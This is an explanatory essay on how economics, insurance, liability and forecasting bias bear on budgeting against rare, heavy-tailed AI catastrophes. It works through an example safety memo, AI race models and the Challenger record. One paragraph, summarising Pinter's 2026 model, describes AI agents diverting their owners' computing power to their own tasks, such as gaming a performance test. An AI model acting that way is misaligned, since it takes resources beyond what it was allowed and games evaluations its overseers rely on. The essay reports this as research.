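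Nordhaus also argues that real tails are thinner than the theorem requires, because scientists have more evidence than a short list of observations. Weitzman had put the chance of eventual warming above 20°C at around 1%, a figure he called unbelievably crude. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide could warm the planet by at most about 12°C. He also found that economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 were surprisingly common, but the tail exponent for the whole set was about 4.2. By his calculation, even a fatter tail with an exponent of 3 would produce an infinite result only if people were more averse to risk than economists normally find.

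The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. For the worst collapses, where output fell by more than 70%, Nordhaus's exponent was only about 2.4, which would produce an infinite result at a level of risk aversion within the range other economists commonly use. All of these countries could also trade with a world that was still functioning, which the victims of a global catastrophe couldn't do.

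Weitzman pointed out in his original paper that replacing infinity with a large number leaves much of the problem unsolved, because the result can depend on where the economist sets the limit. In a reply to his critics, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the "simple basic ideas" than to the theorem's particular form. According to Dethier, a philosopher of science, Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities policymakers should consider. Nordhaus accepts that extreme events can dominate a decision even when the expected loss is finite, and his list of dangers worth watching includes asteroids, financial meltdowns and "robotic enslavement".

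### How much depends on the largest possible loss?

Nordhaus suggests a practical test and illustrates it with building codes. A city might ban construction within 100 metres of a fault after considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year. It should then repeat the analysis with rarer and larger earthquakes. If the distance stops changing, the city can adopt it. If the distance keeps growing, from 200 to 400 to 1,000 metres, the city has no best policy until someone decides which earthquakes to leave out.

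The same test applies to the memo. The next table shows the average loss and the programme's break-even probability for different maximum losses. It also includes an exponent of 0.7, which is typical of some cyber losses.

| Largest possible loss | Average loss, exponent 10/9 | Break-even probability | Average loss, exponent 0.7 | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $46 billion | 2.2% | $109 billion | 0.9% |
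| $10 trillion | $58 billion | 1.7% | $241 billion | 0.4% |
| $100 trillion | $68 billion | 1.5% | $505 billion | 0.2% |
| No limit | $100 billion | 1% | Infinite | Any chance above zero |

With an exponent of 10/9, the average loss levels off slowly as the limit on possible losses rises, and more than a third of the memo's $100 billion average comes from losses above $100 trillion, nearly a year of world output. A planner who thinks such losses are impossible should use a lower average. With an exponent of 0.7, the average roughly doubles each time the limit rises tenfold, so the choice of limit matters more than almost anything else in the calculation. Even then, the memo's 0.1% probability would not justify the programme unless the event could cost around $900 trillion.

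These figures assume that the programme prevents large and small disasters equally well. Nordhaus points out that the worst outcomes are irrelevant to a policy that can't prevent them. If the memo's programme would stop ordinary thieves from stealing a model but couldn't prevent the events that cost more than $1 trillion, its benefit would no longer include 60% of the average loss, and its break-even probability would rise to 2.5%. Someone who defends a budget by pointing to an enormous possible loss therefore has to show that the money would make that particular loss less likely.

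### Does every unlikely disaster have an equal claim?

A common objection is that if a small chance of an AI catastrophe justifies spending, so does a small chance of every other catastrophe, and no society can afford to prevent them all. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that the worry about affordability is sound. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Society would be willing to pay 40% to prevent either one, so an ordinary cost-benefit test approves both projects. These are the results, with welfare measured so that a number closer to zero is better:

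| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 100% | 25% | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 65% | 32.5% | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 42% | 42% | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent exactly one. After paying for the first project, people are poorer, so giving up another 35% hurts them more than the second project helps.

It isn't always right to start with the most attractive project. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, a society that could prevent only one of three catastrophes should choose the first, but the best overall plan is to prevent the other two and not the first. Many small catastrophes can also crowd out a large one. If there are many small catastrophes, and preventing each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should stop after preventing about 17, or about 9 if people are more averse to risk.

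Some disasters are much cheaper to prevent than others, so they don't all have an equal claim on spending. Martin and Pindyck prove that a plan should never include a project whose benefit doesn't cover its cost. Other dangers can also strengthen the case for preventing a particular one. In the two-catastrophe example, society would pay 33% to prevent one catastrophe if the other didn't exist, and more if it did, because people who may lose half their income anyway have more reason to protect what is left.

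The conflict between projects matters only when their combined cost is large compared with the economy. A hundred programmes like the memo's would cost $20 billion, less than 0.1% of a year's US GDP, so a government could judge each of them almost entirely on its own merits. The objection is therefore a good one against enormous safety budgets but a weak one against small ones.

### Are AI losses heavy-tailed?

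Cyberattacks are the closest comparison to AI with a long record of losses, and several analyses find that those losses have extremely heavy tails. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reviews studies that put the tail exponent for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. When the exponent is 1 or less, the average of the fitted distribution is infinite. In practice, this means the recorded average tends to keep rising as more events occur, although no company can lose an infinite amount. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from losses between 2008 and 2020, across business sectors and types of risk. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) describes research that found the same pattern in the number of people whose identities are exposed in a data breach, with an exponent of about 0.7.

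But Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, studied complaints to the French Gendarmerie and found a heavy tail with a finite average. People who report a cybercrime to the police are presumably a different group from the companies in other databases, so both results could be right. The tail depends on which losses are in the data, so a company can't simply copy an exponent from one of these studies into its memo.

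Cyberattacks aren't unusual in this respect. The 2024 review also lists exponents of around 0.9 for one French insurer's marine losses and around 1 for some fire losses. For banks' operational losses, such as fraud and system failures, the exponent was below 1 in six of eight business lines, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of them. People use AI in all of these industries, so it would be a little surprising if losses from AI had much thinner tails.

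There is little direct evidence about AI. Trout and colleagues report that an index of incidents involving frontier AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, although the total roughly quadrupled. They warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. The incident index also combines very different kinds of incidents, and it counts them without measuring the losses they caused.

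Trout and colleagues have only examples of what AI incidents cost. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results that had allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families were suing AI companies for wrongful death. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that the tail is getting heavier. It may be, but the largest loss on record would probably have grown even if the tail had not changed. If the number of incidents quadruples and the mix of loss sizes stays the same, the largest loss under the memo's Pareto distribution will typically be about 3.5 times as big.

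A better argument is that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments at companies, so a single defect could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Many small losses could plausibly become one enormous loss this way, but there is not yet a record from which anyone could estimate an exponent. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a method for insuring AI agents, had to check its categories of loss against a public database of cyber incidents, and it does not estimate how often AI agents cause real insurance claims.

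### What insurers have done about AI

Insurers price unlikely losses for a living, so their treatment of AI is a useful test of how well anyone can do it, but until recently most of them had not tried. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was *silent coverage*, meaning that insurers might have to pay for AI losses under older policies that were priced without considering AI.

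Some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related losses from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own. Other insurers sell new cover for AI risks. Munich Re has insured companies against declining performance of their AI models since 2018, and two specialists, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), entered the market in 2025.

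*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that the market is sorting AI risks by type, with some insurers willing to cover a chatbot's false statements and others focusing on deepfake fraud or copyright claims. The study relied on insurers' public statements, so it doesn't show which claims they would pay.

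The hardest case, in their view, is the failure of a model that many companies use. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one customer but can't readily price a mistake by an AI provider that affects many customers at once. Insurance normally works because a bad year for one customer is an ordinary year for most of the others. When one event can lead every customer to file a claim, selling more policies increases the insurer's risk. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from these shared failures for now.

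They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. If insurers paid the first $50 billion of losses each time the memo's event happened, they would pay about $25 billion on average under the Pareto distribution, and three quarters of the expected loss would be uninsured. A low insurance premium is therefore weak evidence that the expected loss is small, because it reflects only losses up to the policy's limit.

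A high premium or a refusal to insure isn't evidence that a loss is likely. Insurers have to hold more capital against losses that vary widely, even if the expected loss is the same, and they may refuse to cover a risk just because they can't estimate it. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, and several of the other contributors work for insurers or brokers, so they have a commercial interest in the view that AI needs new kinds of cover.

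A disaster could cost more if insurers respond by withdrawing coverage. After 9/11, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted large construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers, investors and customers all pulled back from AI at once. This is a worst case, but it shows why the memo has to state whether its $100 billion includes indirect losses. If that figure covers only direct damage and the total loss would average $1 trillion, the break-even probability falls from 1% to 0.1%, which equals the author's estimate.

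## Why might a company's own budget leave out the worst losses?

A company can estimate the probability of a disaster correctly and still spend too little on preventing it, because much of the loss would fall on other people. Suppose the company in the example memo has $50 billion in assets. The event costs $100 billion on average, but the company would lose only about $25 billion, so the programme's break-even probability for the company is about 4% instead of 1%. Competition can weaken the incentive further, since a company that slows down to be safe may lose business to a rival that doesn't. But a company with a very high market value could lose more from a disaster than its victims do.

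### Companies can't lose more than they own

When a company owes more in damages than it has, it goes bankrupt and the victims never receive the rest. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. The legal economist Steven Shavell gave the standard analysis in *The judgment proof problem* (1986). Shavell (2005) explains that people whose assets would cover any harm they might cause have the right incentive to be careful. People with fewer assets take too little care and take up dangerous activities too often.

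This table applies the idea to the memo, using the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution from the previous section:

| Most the company can lose | Its average loss per event | Its break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| $50 billion | $25 billion | 4% |
| $1 trillion | $46 billion | 2.2% |
| No limit | $100 billion | 1% |

If the true probability is 2%, the programme is worth $400 million to society, twice its cost, but only about $100 million to a company with $50 billion. Its managers could agree with every number in a public cost-benefit analysis and still reject the programme. The top row matters because a company can sometimes run its riskiest work through a subsidiary with few assets. If victims couldn't claim the parent company's money, a subsidiary with $1 billion would break even on the programme only if the disaster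 were certain.

Limited liability also affects which safety measures a company chooses. An emergency shutdown system might do nothing to prevent accidents but stop any of them from costing more than $50 billion, which would save about $75 billion per accident on average. A company with $50 billion in assets would gain nothing from it, because a $50 billion loss would already bankrupt the company.

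Insurance doesn't solve this if companies are free to go without it. In Shavell's 1986 example, someone buys $100,000 of liability cover but would bear only $30,000 of the liability without it, so seven tenths of the premium pays for harm they would never have had to compensate. At the memo's 0.1% probability, a fair premium for full cover would be $100 million, and about three quarters of that would cover losses the company couldn't pay itself.

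Governments can make insurance compulsory. The company then pays for the expected harm in advance through its premiums, and it has a reason to become safer if the insurer charges less for safer systems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence from environmental liability that companies that couldn't pay full damages take less care, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps. But private insurers will probably offer almost no cover for AI catastrophes that cost more than $50 billion, so compulsory private insurance would still leave out most of the memo's expected loss.

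Shavell also considers requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. For heavy-tailed losses, that minimum would have to be enormous, since even a company with $1 trillion in assets would take into account less than half of the average loss. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends compulsory insurance modelled on the insurance for nuclear power. AI developers would have to pay for catastrophic harm whether or not they had been careless, but only up to a limit. This would be an improvement for moderately large disasters, but victims or taxpayers would still bear any losses above the limit.

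### The 37% rule for security spending

Even a company that would bear the whole loss shouldn't spend the full expected loss on prevention. In a well-known model of computer security, from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), the limit is about 37% of the expected loss. The company in the model is deciding how much extra to spend on protecting some information. Its benefit, as in the example memo, is the cut in the chance of a breach multiplied by the loss. The company should spend until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar.

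Suppose the expected loss is $400,000 and the first $100,000 of spending halves the chance of a breach, which reduces the expected loss by $200,000. The next $100,000 lowers the chance to a third of its original level, which reduces the expected loss by only about $67,000 more. On the smooth curve that Gordon and Loeb use for this example, the best amount to spend is $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss. For two broad families of curves, they prove that the best amount is less than 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%.

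This is an upper limit, and the right amount can be zero. If the company in the example would bear only a quarter of the loss, like the memo's company, its expected loss falls to $100,000. The first dollar it spends then reduces that loss by only a dollar, and later dollars reduce it by less, so the best budget falls from $100,000 to zero.

The result assumes that the company faces one threat, doesn't mind risk for its own sake, has no fixed costs to pay before extra security starts to work, and gets less protection from each additional dollar than from the one before. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that optimal spending can reach nearly 50% of the expected loss without breaking any of Gordon and Loeb's formal conditions. It can approach 100% without a technical requirement about the smoothness of the curve relating spending to risk. That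 happens when each dollar removes nearly the same amount of danger until none is left. If $90,000 buys complete protection against an expected loss of $100,000, and half the money buys only half the protection, the company should spend all $90,000.

Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets, so a company that used the 37% rule to set its budget for preventing an AI catastrophe would be applying it to a case they ruled out. The rule is especially misleading if the company counts only its own losses. With a 2% chance of the memo's event, the rule limits spending to 37% of the full expected loss, or about $740 million, which is nearly four times the programme's cost. If the company counts only its own share of the loss, the limit falls to $182 million, slightly less than the programme costs.

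The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) describes the same problem in ordinary cybersecurity. Because attacks on one company also harm others, companies may rationally invest less in security than would be best for society.

### How accounting, disclosure and negligence rules treat unlikely losses

Under US accounting rules, when an existing situation such as a lawsuit might lead to a loss, a company has to classify the loss as "probable", "reasonably possible" or "remote". It records a probable loss in its accounts if it can estimate the amount, and describes a reasonably possible one in the notes. It can usually leave a remote loss out of both. A disaster that might happen someday generally falls outside these categories, because it doesn't come from an existing situation. Even if it were included, a 0.1% chance would surely count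 as remote, whether the loss was $100 or $100 billion.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case about a company that had denied holding merger talks, the US Supreme Court said that an uncertain event's importance to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Under this test, a company may have to tell investors about an unlikely event that could destroy it. But disclosing the event doesn't oblige the company to prevent it, and shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If a company is worth $50 billion, its shareholders would lose the same amount in a $60 billion disaster as in a $6 trillion one.

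Negligence law comes closest to a full cost-benefit analysis. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) uses the modern economic version, in which a precaution is justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. At the memo's 0.1%, the programme costs ten times the expected harm it prevents, so the company could defend skipping it. At 2%, the programme prevents expected harm worth twice its cost, so skipping it would be negligent.

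This standard can partly overcome limited liability. Suppose the probability is 2% and a negligent company has to pay for the whole disaster, up to the value of its assets. Without the programme, the company with $50 billion faces an expected liability of about $500 million. If it spends $200 million on the programme, it has been careful enough and owes nothing, so funding the programme is well worth it. If the law instead made the company pay regardless of how careful it was, the programme would reduce its expected liability by only about $100 million, and the company wouldn't fund it. With the memo's figures, negligence law gives any company with more than about $29 billion in assets a reason to fund the programme whenever it is worth its cost to society.

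Negligence liability works only if a court can judge, after a disaster, how likely the disaster had been and how much the safety programme would have helped. Experts disagree about both for AI. The company could present its own 0.1% estimate as a defence, and the victims would have to show that a reasonable company would have used a higher estimate.

### Why two companies might race when both would rather slow down

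Safety work can also protect competitors that don't pay for it. If a $200 million programme would save each of two companies $150 million in expected losses, the two together would gain $100 million from it, but either one would lose $50 million by funding it alone.

The same problem affects how fast companies develop AI. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies as follows:

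1. Each company can develop AI at any speed from zero to full speed, and can change its speed at any time.
2. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full-speed AI development.
3. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.
4. Better AI raises a company's own profit and lowers its rival's.

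They don't try to estimate real values, so here are some invented ones. At full speed, a company's AI raises its own profit by 20% a year and cuts its rival's by 15%. Safety research advances at half of full speed. Whenever AI is ahead of it, the risk of disaster is 5% a year. The companies discount future profits at 15% a year, and they start level with each other and with safety research. The table gives one company's expected payoff, in years of current profit, if neither company ever changes course:

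| | Rival races at full speed | Rival keeps level with safety |
|---|---|---|
| Company races at full speed | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Company keeps level with safety | 4.0 | 8.0 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 6.7 each when they could have had 8. But real companies can respond to each other. If each knows that its rival will start racing as soon as it does, racing leads to 6.7 instead of 13.3, and both have a reason to hold back.

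Fudenberg and Koh prove that whether restraint can last depends on how dangerous racing is. With these numbers, companies can't sustain restraint if the risk is below 2.5% a year. Between 2.5% and 10%, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 10%, permanent racing isn't stable, because a company would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing.

An accurate estimate of the risk isn't enough to make companies cautious. Two companies that agreed on a 10% chance of disaster over five years (about 2.1% a year) would both race. They wouldn't see this as a dilemma, because each would expect slightly more profit from racing than from holding back. This calculation counts only the companies' own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

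Secrecy makes restraint harder. At a 5% annual risk, the threat of retaliation works in this example if companies discover each other's hidden progress within about three years. At 3%, they must discover it within about six and a half months. Faster safety research helps, because companies give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety research advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, restraint would become possible at an annual risk of 1%. But in the model, safety research advances by itself, so Fudenberg and Koh don't explain who would pay to speed it up.

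### How much would a common rule help?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition might speed up three AI labs during a period of very fast progress. A catastrophe at any of the labs would ruin all of them, but each lab considers only its own loss. Each also hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early. If all the labs slowed down together, none would fall behind the others.

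In Gan's main scenario, three competing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a single research limit chosen to maximise their combined expected profits, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 6%. Gan doesn't count harm to anyone outside the labs, so this limit could still be far too lax for society, even though it is much safer than the race.

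A lab that adopts the common limit alone achieves much less. Its rivals reduce the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. Extra safety spending also loses some of its effect, because labs respond by increasing their research share. Gan starts with every lab devoting 5% of its computing power to safety, close to what Anthropic reports for its research computing. When Gan raises this to 25%, the labs increase their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 54%. With the same safety spending and a common limit on research, it would be about 4%.

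This is why Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to have little effect on the speed of AI development. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026, promising internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, but the accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. The audits could still make AI safer, and Gan's model doesn't measure how well they work. An agreement among competitors to slow their research might also raise antitrust concerns.

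Gan's results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the model reproduces an 18-month race, so the model isn't evidence that competition is that strong. If the starting risk is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a smaller but still large reduction. Below a starting risk of about 12%, the model can't reproduce the 18-month race at any strength of competition, so these results are of little use to someone who thinks the danger is around 1%.

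### Do investors and customers reward safety?

The best reason to doubt that companies will neglect safety is that some of them are worth so much. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars. Suppose the memo's company is worth $2 trillion. If the disaster scared away enough customers to cut that value by 5%, shareholders would lose $100 billion, as much as the average harm to society. The company would break even on the programme at a disaster probability of 1%, just as society does. If any such disaster would destroy the company, its break-even probability would be 0.05%, and the programme would be worthwhile even at the memo's own estimate.

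For a very valuable company, reputation could matter more than limited liability. But protecting its reputation gives the company little more reason to prevent a disaster a hundred times worse than the one that would destroy it. This incentive also depends on customers blaming the company and having an alternative. And a high valuation creates pressure in the other direction, since the company has to keep improving its models to justify it. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and AI labs will have to outpace competitors to earn a return on that money.

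Competition can favour safety when a careless company bears the consequences. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with AI models using a game in which unsafe development moves a company forward 1.5 steps per round instead of 1, but raises its chance of losing all its winnings. Players therefore have a selfish reason to be careful, but that reason is much weaker when one company's mistake can ruin everyone.

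In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models businesses that use the same AI provider and finds a similar incentive. For example, several travel agencies might run chatbots that sometimes give customers bad legal advice. An agency with fewer such accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The agencies therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

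The AI provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its improvements to customers. All the agencies might gain if they jointly paid for a safer model, but each negotiates its fee separately. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard would increase investment, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy's model covers frequent, fairly small errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophes, so it is a good reason to expect companies to fix embarrassing chatbots, but not to expect them to prepare for the memo's $100 billion event.

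Customers also have trouble telling which companies are safe. The Bank of Canada's *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* models companies whose clients can't see how much they spend on security. The companies may try to signal that they are careful, but they still invest too little. In the model, a regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of security or making companies, instead of clients, bear the cost of attacks.

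Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, considers AI agents that divert computing power from their owners' work to tasks of their own, such as gaming a performance test. The agents also care about their company's profits. As they divert more computing power, companies need fewer workers and wages fall. This makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents less reason to divert more.

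This restraint weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt every company. The disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' test scores, so useful work becomes less attractive to the agents as the danger grows. Each company also ignores its own small effect on the shared risk when it decides how much AI to install. For rough estimates, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied little diversion and little added danger for now. This is weak evidence because the models were in effect assessing systems like themselves. The more useful result is that people can end up better off if every company moves a little money from buying AI capacity to checking its AI agents. If companies just spend more on checking, higher wages can offset part of the benefit.

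## Do organizations bend risk estimates toward the cheaper answer?

People with a stake in a forecast often lean toward the answer that suits them, and many of them seem to believe it. In the clearest laboratory studies, forecasts from people with opposing stakes differ by about a factor of two. Correcting for a bias of that size wouldn't justify the programme in the example memo, which breaks even only if the true risk is ten times the author's estimate. Some organizations have been much further off. Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at a thousandth of what their engineers did. Nobody knows how common such errors are, and nobody seems to have properly tested whether estimates of AI risk tend to be too low or too high.

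### Guessing a judge's award

The best evidence comes from mock lawsuits. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages of evidence about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. They randomly assigned half the students to be plaintiffs suing for $100,000 and the other half to be defendants. A judge had set an award after reading the same material, and the students earned money or course credit for guessing it accurately. Each plaintiff then had half an hour to settle with a defendant, and every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees.

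The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs that negotiated without further instructions, plaintiffs' guesses of the award averaged $21,783 more than defendants'. Both sides had the same evidence and the same reward for accuracy, so their roles are the obvious explanation for the gap. In earlier experiments of this kind, plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants'.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, trace the bias to selective evaluation of information. A manager could reach a low estimate the same way, without lying, by accepting reassuring reports and looking for flaws in alarming ones.

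In a budget memo, a lean by a factor of two matters only when the estimate is already close to the break-even point.

### Wishful forecasts

A lawsuit gives people a side to argue for as well as a financial stake. *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) tested the effect of a financial stake alone. In the experiment, 145 Oxford students looked at charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price. "Farmers" earned more if the price turned out high, and "bakers" earned more if it turned out low. Both groups also received a bonus for accuracy.

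The farmers predicted prices £452 higher than the bakers did. That figure excludes 13 students who admitted to shading their answers, and including them reduces the gap to £390. The gap was £635 on the charts that students felt least sure about and £269 on the others. The gap didn't shrink when Mayraz raised the maximum accuracy bonus from £1 to £5.

Mayraz's explanation is that hopes distort beliefs directly, whatever the mistake will cost. For an event that either happens or doesn't, his model says:

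*odds you believe = odds you would believe with no stake × e^(−optimism × what the event would cost you)*

In this model, the bias would be harder to notice in estimates of rare disasters. Suppose someone's stake in the outcome leads them to divide the odds by ten. A 50% chance then becomes 9%, an error that would soon show up over repeated forecasts. A 1% chance becomes 0.1%. That difference looks harmless, but in the example memo it turns a programme that breaks even into one that returns ten cents on the dollar. Mayraz tested the model on wheat prices, however, so it is only a conjecture that wishes bias estimates of rare disasters in this way.

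The experiment may not be reliable. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, tried to repeat it online with 181 people and got the opposite result. Bakers predicted prices $427 higher than farmers did, so people leaned toward the outcome that would hurt them. The new study changed several details, including how it rewarded accuracy, but a robust effect should still have appeared. The same researchers found optimism among cattle producers predicting the price of bulls, but it disappeared when they gave the producers more information about each animal.

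A threat of harm may produce wishful thinking more reliably than a hope of gain. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, briefly showed people one of two patterns and asked which they had seen. One pattern carried a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money. Their answers did not affect that chance, so they had nothing to gain by misreading the pattern.

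In four experiments, 1,114 people correctly identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns but only 69.8% of the threatening ones. The difference ranged from about 4 to 17 percentage points across experiments and was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. In a fifth experiment with 600 people, it appeared again when the researchers described the stakes as losses. When they described the same stakes as gains, people became slightly pessimistic.

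Organizations estimating the risk of disasters also face a threatened loss and ambiguous evidence. However, these participants were choosing between two patterns, not deciding whether a risk was 0.1% or 1%. Engelmann and colleagues also cite a review of many psychology studies, which found that desires influenced people's predictions of what would happen but not the probabilities they stated. This finding counts against blaming a low stated probability on wishful thinking.

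An organization could reduce its members' errors or make them worse. Seybert (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, ran two laboratory markets in which people bet heavily on outcomes they wanted. Other traders took the large bets as a sign of good information, so trading made wishful beliefs worse. Employees could make the same mistake if they see their company invest billions in a product and assume somebody has checked the risks.

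### Did mortgage traders believe their own forecasts?

It matters whether people who give convenient estimates believe them, because a penalty for lying won't correct a sincere mistake. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) looks for evidence in what financiers did with their own money before the US housing crash.

The researchers used the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference to identify mid-level managers who traded or issued mortgage securities. They then searched public records for the homes these managers had bought and sold. Anyone who expected a crash had good reason to sell a second home, or at least not to buy one. For comparison, the researchers traced stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and lawyers who didn't specialise in property.

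The mortgage managers bought more housing between 2004 and 2006, mainly by buying second homes and moving into more expensive houses. Their homes were significantly worse investments than those of the comparison groups. Managers did especially badly if their firms sold the securities or if their firms' shares later performed poorly.

This is evidence against the idea that they knew what was coming and sold bad securities anyway. But some could have hedged by betting against housing shares, which the records wouldn't show, and they weren't buying the subprime homes at the centre of the crisis. It's also unclear whether their jobs made them optimistic or optimists chose those jobs. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rational person with the same information might have missed the bubble too.

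### Ignoring a risk isn't the same as bending an estimate

People overlook rare dangers even when they have no motive to. Howard Kunreuther, the economist behind the flood example in the first section, spent decades studying homeowners who don't insure against disasters. Many treat a small annual chance of disaster as zero. Some buy insurance after a flood and drop it after a few dry years, although the danger hasn't changed and they would bear much of the loss themselves.

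These homeowners are neglecting the probability, whereas a motivated estimate depends on who gains from it. The two mistakes can lead to the same memo, but they need different corrections. Kunreuther restated an annual flood risk as a chance over 25 years, which should help someone who was ignoring the risk. But someone who wants a low answer can just as easily find a reason to doubt the 25-year figure.

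A company could check whether the wish to save money has influenced its risk estimate by asking whether the estimate would change if another department paid for the safety programme. Companies rarely do this, so outsiders have to look for other evidence of that motive, usually after a disaster.

### The space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures, and managers gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

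NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million. With a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been 39%.

Feynman also collected estimates for the main engines alone:

| Who estimated | Chance that the engines would cause a failure on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
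| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The order of the estimates is suggestive, since the highest came from the outsider and the lowest from the people who had to defend the programme. But the engines caused neither disaster, a record that fits the first three estimates comfortably and is somewhat better than you would expect from the independent engineer's figure. The two losses therefore show that management was wrong about the shuttle as a whole, but they don't show who was right about the engines.

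A realistic figure would have hurt NASA, because the shuttle was politically unpopular and the agency had promised Congress cheap and frequent flights. Feynman suggested that the managers might have given their number to protect their funding, or might have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

There is some documentary evidence of motive. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the NASA engineer Harry Jones recounts that an analysis during the Apollo programme gave the Moon missions less than a 5% chance of success. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the risk assessments. Later, NASA needed a risk estimate for a shuttle that would carry plutonium. The record of similar solid-fuel boosters suggested about 1 failure in 40 launches, but the agency decided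 to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers wrote that the analysts had disregarded the data "apparently per sponsor direction".

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed that the managers were dishonest, concluding that those who approved the launch had followed NASA's rules and believed they were acting properly. Each time a flight returned safely with damaged seals, the damage seemed more normal. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which one had failed in a test, and officials called this a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals weren't designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

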